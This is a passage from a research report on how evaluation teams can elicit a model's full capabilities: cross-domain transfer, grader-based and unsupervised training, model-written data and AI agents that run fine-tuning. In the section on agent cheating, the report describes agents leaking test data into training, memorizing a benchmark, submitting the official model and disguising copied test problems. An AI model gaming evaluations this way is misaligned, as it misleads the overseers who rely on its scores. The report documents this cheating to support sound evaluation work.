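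It also shows that a large dataset need not take much expert time. The manuals already existed, a model wrote the questions, and experts contributed mainly to the test. A dataset takes more expert time when it has to cover knowledge that the model lacks and nobody has written down.

### Which domains should be cheap to elicit

Elicitation should take the fewest examples in domains that a model has already read a great deal about and where a good answer is long. Programming, mathematics and explaining published science fit this description, at least for large models. A few dozen good demonstrations may be enough to bring out most of the skill. If refusals are the only obstacle, the team may need no domain examples, as with gpt-oss-120b on the long-form biology questions.

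Practical laboratory work probably requires more examples. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, so the model may never have read it, and it consists of many separate details that an example about one procedure may not cover. This may be one reason OpenAI's synthetic data helped so little with protocol debugging. Classified or proprietary information has the same problem unless the team already has documents to train on.

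Two other situations can make elicitation harder, even in a familiar domain. A small model may lack the skill that a few examples would bring out in a larger one. And when a model could outperform the available experts, the team needs a grader that can recognise work better than the experts' own.

A team that doesn't know whether the model already has the skill can start with about 30 varied demonstrations and train on 1, 4, 16 and then all of them. A large jump from the first few examples suggests the skill was already there. A slow, continuing rise suggests the model is still learning and more data would help. If performance doesn't improve, the demonstrations may be poor or the model may lack the basics, and buying hundreds more of the same kind would be premature.

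Under the illustrative budget for agent tasks, 30 demonstrations would cost about $26,000, compared with $220,000 for the 250 training tasks in an evenly split dataset of 500. The 250 test tasks would still cost $220,000, because a team needs enough of them to measure the score accurately, however few examples it trains on. For eight domains, the total would fall from $3.5 million to about $2 million, of which about $1.8 million would pay for testing.

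## Using data from one domain to test another

The illustrative budget assumed that a dataset is useless outside its own domain. If that is too pessimistic, a team with no virology data could fine-tune on chemistry or programming tasks and get closer to the model's best virology score. In the experiments so far, data from another domain has usually helped a little, occasionally helped a lot, and sometimes made the model much worse.

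Transfer was strong in the password-locked models, but the experiments below use ordinary models with no planted lock.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Answer format carries over easily between domains, which can help or hurt test scores. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles with one prompt layout. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, when tested with the same layout, but only 1.8% with a different one. Because the same model took both tests, its knowledge of maths can't explain the difference.

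Fine-tuning in one domain can also change a model's willingness to answer in another. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on long worked solutions to maths problems made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models' reasoning justified compliance on grounds such as "for educational purposes". Harmless data may therefore unintentionally have a little of the same effect as helpful-only training.

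Ren and colleagues also tested whether reasoning habits transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions, rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. Countdown involves no science, so the gain probably came from habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails.

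Tool habits can transfer between similar tools. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions with a search engine, and its score at shopping on a simulated website rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, but afterward it searched for the key details. There is little other evidence of such transfer because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out, the main earlier transfer studies trained models without tools.

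Training data from one domain is less useful for another that depends on factual knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions they started from. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.1 points in maths and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. In a controlled experiment with 40,000 problems per domain, training on maths or code again did not help on these tests.

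Hu and colleagues also found that a finance-trained model got worse at law and medicine, which they take as a sign that knowledge-heavy subjects have little in common. This part of the evidence is weak. Before the training, the model had scored only 3.3% on the medical test PubMedQA, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so the scores probably reflected how well the model followed the answer format more than what it knew about medicine.

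Models also seem to need a separate training signal to learn what makes a good answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, graded by a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of answers), improved maths and code almost as much as maths training did. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and gains from training on answers that a program can check levelled off early. Maths data would therefore be a poor substitute where experts judge quality, as when they review a laboratory plan.

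None of these experiments tested specialist laboratory procedure. The closest evidence is OpenAI's result with gpt-oss-120b, where even biology data barely improved protocol debugging.

### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 automatically gradable problems in maths, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output or input without running it). They then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, each on 3,000 problems from one domain, and tested every copy on all six domains.

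Scores in maths, code and science rose readily after training on other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and table tasks improved little without training data from those domains. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes.

Outside data helped with the easier maths and programming tests, but much less with the harder ones, AIME (competition maths) and LiveCodeBench. This is discouraging for dangerous-capability testing, where the result usually depends on the hard tasks.

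Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy on all 18,000 problems, and it generally matched or beat the specialists. This shows that domains can share a model, but not that one domain's data can replace another's, because the copy was trained on 3,000 problems from every domain.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison on the same six domains, but took their science questions from a different source. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 1,000 problems per domain. This time simulation did benefit from outside data, as training on tables raised its score by 14.6 points. Training on maths raised it by only 5.0 points, and maths was among the least useful sources overall.

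*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite result for maths. Training on one of four domains and testing on another improved on the original model in nine of twelve pairings. Maths was the best training source, adding 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training on database queries lowered the maths result by 4.0 points. These figures are statistical bounds on accuracy rather than raw scores, which may explain some of the disagreement.

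### Does transfer follow pretraining?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on what a model was pretrained on. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning might bring out those skills. The data probably included fewer logic grids and tables, so the model would have to learn those skills from examples. This fits the finding that eliciting a known skill takes far less data than teaching a new one. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each domain was in the pretraining data, and other results fit the explanation less well.

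When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on maths, its average programming score fell from 67.5% to 64.2%, even though code should be an easy domain to improve with outside data.

Training on other domains helped even with logic, which should be a hard case. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's score on zebra puzzles, which are logic grids solved from clues, rose from 0.3% to 21.5% after training on maths and to 31.2% after training on code. Training on similar puzzles raised it to 34.6%, so code data produced about 90% of the gain that puzzle data did. The instruction-trained version of the model scored 31.5% without any of this training, so the base model's near-zero score was probably a failure to follow the instructions.

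Answer format may also explain part of Cheng and colleagues' result on logic. They tested three public 7B models, trained on maths or on science and related subjects, and none scored above 1% on zebra puzzles. The scoring gave partial credit, so a model that filled in the grid at random would probably have done better. The prompt asked for the grid in a strict data format, and the models may not have produced it. If so, a few examples of the format would have helped more than thousands of logic puzzles.

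The evidence on maths is also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues argue that the model has already seen so much maths that further training improves only a narrow skill, which would make maths a poor source. In the study of statistical bounds, maths was both the best source and the hardest domain to improve.

Pretraining probably matters, but these numbers suggest that it also matters how much of the low score comes from what METR calls spurious failures, such as unreadable answers. A team can check this more easily, and data from almost any domain might fix such failures.

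Yang and colleagues offer a way to predict transfer during training. A gradient is the list of small weight changes that would increase the model's loss on some data most quickly, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. For a step on domain A,

change in loss on domain B ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot product multiplies the gradients from domains A and B entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and training on A lowers the loss on B. In the experiments, tables aligned with science, simulation and logic, while maths and code aligned weakly or negatively with almost every other domain. Training more on the domains that aligned with others, while also accounting for where the model was learning fastest, raised the average score from 31.8% with an equal mix to 33.9%.

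The alignments were all weak, at most about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Calculating them also requires some graded tasks from both domains, so the method could help a team choose among datasets but not test a domain where the team has no graded tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training method affects transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of maths problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B as demonstrations, while reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. Each score below is an average over four tests.

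| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both worked on maths. They differed most on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, where supervised fine-tuning cut the score by more than half. Almost all of its average gain on other reasoning tasks came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other three tests, the average score rose by 0.9 points with supervised fine-tuning and 9.5 with reinforcement learning.

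Ren and colleagues got a different result from the same base model by training for longer. After one pass through 20,480 maths solutions, they too found that supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly. After eight passes, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1% to 63.3% and its score on LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. Instruction-following rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, whereas in Huan and colleagues' experiment it fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Many scores dipped before they recovered, so a team that stops early could wrongly conclude that the data doesn't transfer.

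Repeating a small dataset worked better than going through a larger one once. With equal training steps, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while training on 20,480 solutions once gave 46.8%.

The gains depended on good solutions and a capable model. Training on a lower-quality maths set cut the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse even with the good data.

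Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes partly from stopping supervised fine-tuning too soon. Forgetting is still a risk, however. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. Forgetting also depends on the model. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B could improve outside the training domain, while two Qwen models tended to forget.

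The source of the demonstrations may explain some of this variation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on solutions from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma, which is from a different model family, forgot far more. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites other recent work in which demonstrations close to the model's own output reduced forgetting. A virologist's notes are probably less like a model's output than another model's solutions, so expert-written demonstrations may cause more forgetting than occurred in these experiments. Neither Huan and colleagues' comparison nor Ren and colleagues' main experiment used demonstrations written by people.

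### When training lowers other scores

Reinforcement learning can do serious damage too. Across Hu and colleagues' 18 public models, scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the training domains and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Individual losses can be much larger:

- When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on Countdown alone, its average programming score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%.
- Cheng and colleagues compared a mixed set of maths problems with a set of mostly harder ones. The harder set gave a better AIME score (21.7% against 15.8%) but a worse score on the programming test HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%).
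- Xi and colleagues trained a 7B agent in BabyAI, a simple grid world, and its online shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on the list.

Such losses can make a safety evaluation misleading. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on cyberattack tasks and then runs its whole test suite on that version. The biology score could be lower than the original model's, and the developer might conclude that the model is safe in biology when the training had only disrupted its answers.

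The team can avoid this by keeping the original model and every fine-tuned version, and evaluating all of them on each domain's development set. It then evaluates the best model for each domain on that domain's test set. This uses more computing time but little extra expert time. The team should choose models by their development scores because the highest of several noisy test scores tends to be too high.

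If the team wants a single model, it can mix the domains or train on them one after the other. Xi and colleagues trained an agent on shopping and then on TextCraft, a game about crafting items. Its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained on TextCraft alone.

Mixing can still weaken a specialist skill. When Li and colleagues trained a model on maths, code and puzzles together, it got its best overall average, 56.6%, but scored 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone. Mixing also requires data from every domain, so it doesn't make up for a missing dataset.

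### Which datasets would cover five domains?

A team can use Xi and colleagues' results to work out how many datasets it would need. They trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in each of five environments and tested every version in all five. The environments were WebShop (shopping), SearchQA (search), ALFWorld (household tasks), TextCraft and BabyAI.

The table below converts their scores into the share of the gap recovered, using the score after training on a domain's own data as the ceiling. For example, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, while training on WebShop's own data raised it to 86.50. SearchQA data therefore recovered 18.48 of 57.91 points, or 32%. A negative number means the score fell.

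| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 100% | 14% | 15% | −4% | 56% |
| SearchQA | 32% | 100% | 3% | −15% | 61% |
| TextCraft | 17% | 7% | 100% | 8% | 50% |
| ALFWorld | 10% | −11% | 5% | 100% | 27% |
| BabyAI | −32% | −12% | 12% | 2% | 100% |

If a team accepts data from another domain only when it recovers at least half the gap, BabyAI is the only domain that doesn't need its own dataset. Data from WebShop, SearchQA or TextCraft would work for it, so four datasets cover all five domains. With a threshold of 30%, SearchQA data could also replace WebShop data, and three datasets would be enough. But the team would then record a WebShop score of 47 for a model that can reach at least 86.

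Even these shares may be too generous, because the domain's own data may not bring out everything the model can do.

The savings are also modest. At the illustrative budget's price for agent tasks, datasets for five domains would cost $2.2 million. Reusing another domain's training set for the fifth would save $220,000, or 10%, because the fifth domain would still need its own test tasks.

The table may not apply to other models. With the 3B version of Qwen2.5, the best data from another domain recovered only 37% of BabyAI's gap, so all five domains would need their own datasets. Training on BabyAI also raised the 3B model's shopping score by 13 points, but lowered the 7B model's by 18.

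Li and colleagues' results show a different problem, which arises when a team combines its chosen datasets. Puzzle data alone recovered 60% of the small gap in programming (3.9 of 6.5 points), so by the same rule maths and puzzle datasets would cover maths, puzzles and code. But when the researchers trained one model on both, its programming score fell by 22.6 points. The two datasets cover all three domains only if the team trains a separate model on each dataset.

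A team can't make such a table for a domain in which it has no tasks. With a small development set, it can try every dataset it already owns before paying for a new one. If one raises the score, the team has learned with very little expert work that the earlier score was too low. If none does, the model may still have the skill, and the team needs data from the domain itself to find out.

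## Doing without expert-written data

When no existing dataset raises a model's score, a team can still try to avoid paying experts to write examples. It can instead use a grader, labels the model produces itself, or examples written by another model, or it can give the whole fine-tuning job to an AI agent. All of these reduce how much experts have to write, but experts are usually still needed for other tasks.

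### A grader in place of demonstrations

The simplest way to train with a grader is expert iteration, which Greenblatt and colleagues used on password-locked models. Despite the name, no human expert has to do the task.

1. Collect tasks without solutions, and a grader that can score attempts at them.
2. Have the model make several attempts at each task.
3. Score every attempt and keep the best ones, with a limit per task so that easy tasks don't crowd out the rest.
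4. Fine-tune the model on the attempts it kept, as if they were demonstrations.
5. Repeat with the improved model until its score on the development set stops rising.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning also use the bad attempts, by making them less likely. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

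Both methods therefore need the model to succeed now and then, and getting the first successes is known as the exploration problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for k independent attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. At 0.01%, the chance is about 1%, and the team would need 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Success rates easily get this low on long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time completes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts, and at 40% per step, it completes the task in 0.01%.

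Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, report that their model attempted each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, a maths competition, 128 times. It solved none, so there was nothing to reward in 3,840 attempts. It solved two of the 2025 problems.

How much a low success rate matters depends on how attempts are graded. When a program checks the answer, extra attempts require only computing time. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes grading each attempt, finding one success costs about $2,500 at a 1% success rate and $250,000 at 0.01%. A human demonstration of an agent task costs about $880 in the illustrative budget, so buying one is cheaper once the success rate falls below about 3%, provided that somebody can do the task.

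A team can also make success more common by giving partial credit for finishing some of the steps, or by starting with easier versions of the task. A few rough demonstrations helped in the experiments with password-locked models. Measuring the success rate first is worthwhile, but 100 failures in a row only show that the rate is probably below 3%.

### Reinforcement learning from a single problem

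When a model already succeeds sometimes, it can improve with very few training tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one maths problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems. The model tries a different solution each time, so one problem can supply thousands of attempts.

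Most of the 37.6-point gain came from the model learning to format its answers properly. Wang, Yang and colleagues put the improvement beyond formatting at 8.6 points. Formatting errors are spurious failures in METR's sense, and a team could fix them by simpler means.

The choice of model matters too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random. Its MATH500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when only correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. This difference between models fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation of why Qwen transfers well, and it makes a result from Qwen alone weak evidence about other models.

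Another objection is that this kind of training may add no new ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that pretrained models solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions if both get enough attempts. This is little drawback for elicitation, which aims to make an existing skill reliable. But it suggests that training on one problem won't be enough where the model lacks the facts, as it may in laboratory work. These experiments were also all in mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

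### Labels the model works out for itself

Wen and colleagues tried to do without the outside grader as well. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It searches for the set of true-or-false labels that is most coherent according to the model, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

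The algorithm scores a set of labels in two ways. It hides each label in turn and measures the probability the pretrained model assigns to it given all the others. It also counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The weight α usually starts at 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, plus the reverse of each. Suppose the model gives each label a 90% probability when the labels are sensible. The score is then 50 × 4 × ln(0.9), or about −21. If the labels instead mark both honesty and cheating as the more harmless option, each label might get only 50%, and the score would be about −139.

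Calling all four claims true is a problem, because identical labels are easy to predict. At 95% each, the first part of the score is −10. The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice, which brings the total to −14, so the absurd labels beat the sensible ones. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone did leave many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
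2. Pick another example and ask the model for its most probable label, given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change with probability e^(change in score / temperature), where the temperature drops as the search goes on.

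With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. This lets the search undo early mistakes. Even when the first labels were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of the first three tasks.

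| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

For helpfulness, each reference label comes from one human rater, which may be why ICM outperformed these labels. The blog task is the most relevant to elicitation because the model was better at it than people, who got about 60% right. A team relying on human labels would have missed this ability.

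Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog made the stronger claim that another Claude model preferred an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku to its human-supervised counterpart.

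People still have to collect the questions and candidate answers, describe what counts as a good answer, supply the consistency rule, and check that the model applies the description as intended. ICM only labels answers, so a team that wants to improve them must also add reinforcement learning, which brings the exploration problem.

ICM can only bring out concepts that are already natural to the model. To show this, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model had no way to learn this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM could fail in the same way on tacit laboratory knowledge if the model has never read about it.

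### How well unsupervised elicitation has held up

Much simpler methods work nearly as well on the same tests. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues recovered 53–93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones, just by putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. A method that fed the model's own predictions back as examples, and corrected contradictions among them, recovered 83–100%. So most of the gap on these tests probably came from the model not understanding the task or the answer format.

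The advantage of correct labels also grew with the amount of data. When the training set grew from 2,000 to around 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. They did not test ICM on the larger training set.

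They had trouble reproducing ICM at all. On the helpfulness task, its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A team without correct labels couldn't have known when to stop. They also found that, on the misconceptions test, the consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which responses had to share a label, so one obviously false response could reveal the labels of the others.

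Compute is another obstacle, because each step runs the model once for every example labelled so far. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 chips. Labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs, or 3.3 million for 2,560 examples.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It treats ICM and similar methods as a search for the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model. When correct labels are few, preferring such answers keeps the model from fitting them too closely. The same reasoning suggests that these methods can fail when a mistaken belief appears throughout the training text, because it can then be just as coherent as a true one.

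Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested three conditions that are common in practice but absent from the usual tests:

- **Something else stands out more than the truth.** When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning.
- **Nearly all the examples are of one kind.** One test asked for malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 50%, 1% or none were malicious.
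- **Some questions have no clear answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

No method reliably did well on any of the three. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding training on an easier labelled task, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, so ICM itself might have done somewhat better.

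Dangerous-capability tests are likely to meet all three conditions. For instance, a model might fail 99% of its attempts at hard tasks. Access is also a problem, because these experiments used pretrained models that had no instruction training, and outside evaluators often get only the finished model.

### Examples written by models

Another option is to have a model write the examples. In an early method, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 produced about 52,000 new instructions from 175 tasks written by people and was then trained on the results. That dataset was general, but more recent methods first identify what a particular model is bad at and then generate examples for that.

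*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. Each item tests a small skill, such as citing the right statute.

1. The model under test answers every question, and another model marks the answers against the rubrics.
2. A language model describes the skill behind each rubric item, and the system groups similar skills into a tree, from broad to narrow.
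3. The system calculates the pass rate for each branch and selects the weak ones. It can choose a broad branch or a narrow one, but each must cover more than 30 rubric items.
4. A model writes 40 new questions for each weak branch, and a teacher model answers them.
5. The team fine-tunes the model under test on about 1,000 of these examples.

The Scale AI researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing what to write about. One picked questions at random from the same field, and the other, EvalTree, grouped whole questions instead of rubric items. The table gives average scores on six finance and seven legal tests that were not used in the diagnosis.

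| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT beat random selection by an average of 4.2 points in finance and 2.0 in law, with two of the four models accounting for most of the gains. The smaller differences may be noise, since the study's error margins cover variation between repeated answers from one trained model, not between training runs. CRAFT with Qwen3-4B averaged 53.0 on the legal tests in the main comparison but 50.4 in a separate one. Targeting can also hurt performance. On questions about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random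 selection.

The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it measures the value of choosing topics well, but not how much model-written data helped overall. The method also relied heavily on experts, who wrote the 1,161 PRBench questions and 20,443 rubric items used in its diagnosis. A team testing virology skills would first have to commission an equivalent set.

Li and colleagues at Baidu built a closed loop that also starts from failures but allows for causes other than data. They group test questions by the information provided, the type of task, the operations needed and the required form of the answer. They then find the group in which the model does badly, work out what kind of training text would exercise that skill, and test the change in a controlled experiment.

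In one case the model's score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14 after further pretraining. The failures had to do with the form of the answers, though they looked like a loss of reasoning ability. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because an error in the training set-up had stopped it from learning when to end a response. Fixing the error raised the score to 66.44 with no change to the data, so buying reasoning examples in response to the drop would have wasted money.

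The other case was the maths model that had solved none of the 2026 AIME problems. The researchers found that it failed on particular combinations of operations, such as counting while keeping track of several constraints. They trained it on synthetic examples chosen to exercise its weakest combinations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model then solved eight of the 30 problems from each year (26.67%), up from two for 2025 and none for 2026. It therefore had some successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

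Eight problems is a small number, and counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds is generous. The diagnosis also used the evaluation problems, so the chosen examples may suit that test particularly well.

The quality of model-written examples is limited by the ability of the model that writes them. In the table of ICM results, labels from GPT-4o were ten points worse than correct labels on the misconceptions test. The synthetic protocol errors that o3 wrote for OpenAI barely improved gpt-oss-120b's protocol debugging.

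### AI agents that run the fine-tuning

An AI agent can combine all of these methods, choosing the data, writing the training code and trying again when a run fails. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, the name of a benchmark on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. The study uses four pretrained models and seven benchmarks.

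In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. Putting examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 18.1%.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper, gives scores for several agents that trained one of the four models, Qwen3-4B-Base:

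| Benchmark | Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | – | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 4.9 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
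| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 79% of the gap, with the official version as the ceiling. The best agent in March recovered 36%, although that figure covers all four models. No agent is best at everything, so a team could run several and keep the best result for each domain.

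Much of the improvement probably comes from better formatting. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model got 4.9%. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% on average mostly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly, and that going further will be harder.

Agents also mostly find data instead of creating it. In the March study, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, usually with public datasets. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 downloaded a programming dataset, found that training on all 203,178 examples took too long, and used 20,000 and later 30,000 instead. The trained model solved 37.3% of the programming problems, up from zero. The run cost $4.62 for the agent and at most about $30 for the chip, but it depended on a dataset the agent could download, and nobody has published a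 similar one for growing viruses.

Other teams have built systems to make agents better at preparing training data. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), DataMaster records the findings from each attempt at preparing data, and ANDES uses reports on the model's failures to decide which examples to generate next. RSI-Dojo produces practice tasks for training agents to do post-training.

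### Cheating by agents

An agent told to raise a score may find ways to do it without improving the model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit every run. In one round of audits, it flagged 23 cases, across five agents, of test data getting into the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times to make the model memorize it. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted the official model. Other cases would be harder to catch. Opus 4.6 copied test problems and renamed the functions in them. It also studied which questions the model had failed and wrote training examples to match them.

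Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the averages should include little cheating, though the auditing model can miss cheating or flag legitimate runs. In a capability evaluation, undetected cheating would do the same harm as any other leak of test items, so a team that uses agents should keep its test questions where the agent can't reach them and check the training data for near-copies of them.

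### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built stronger protections into a similar experiment. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

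The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each run. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only some of them. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42% but the geometric mean is 26%.

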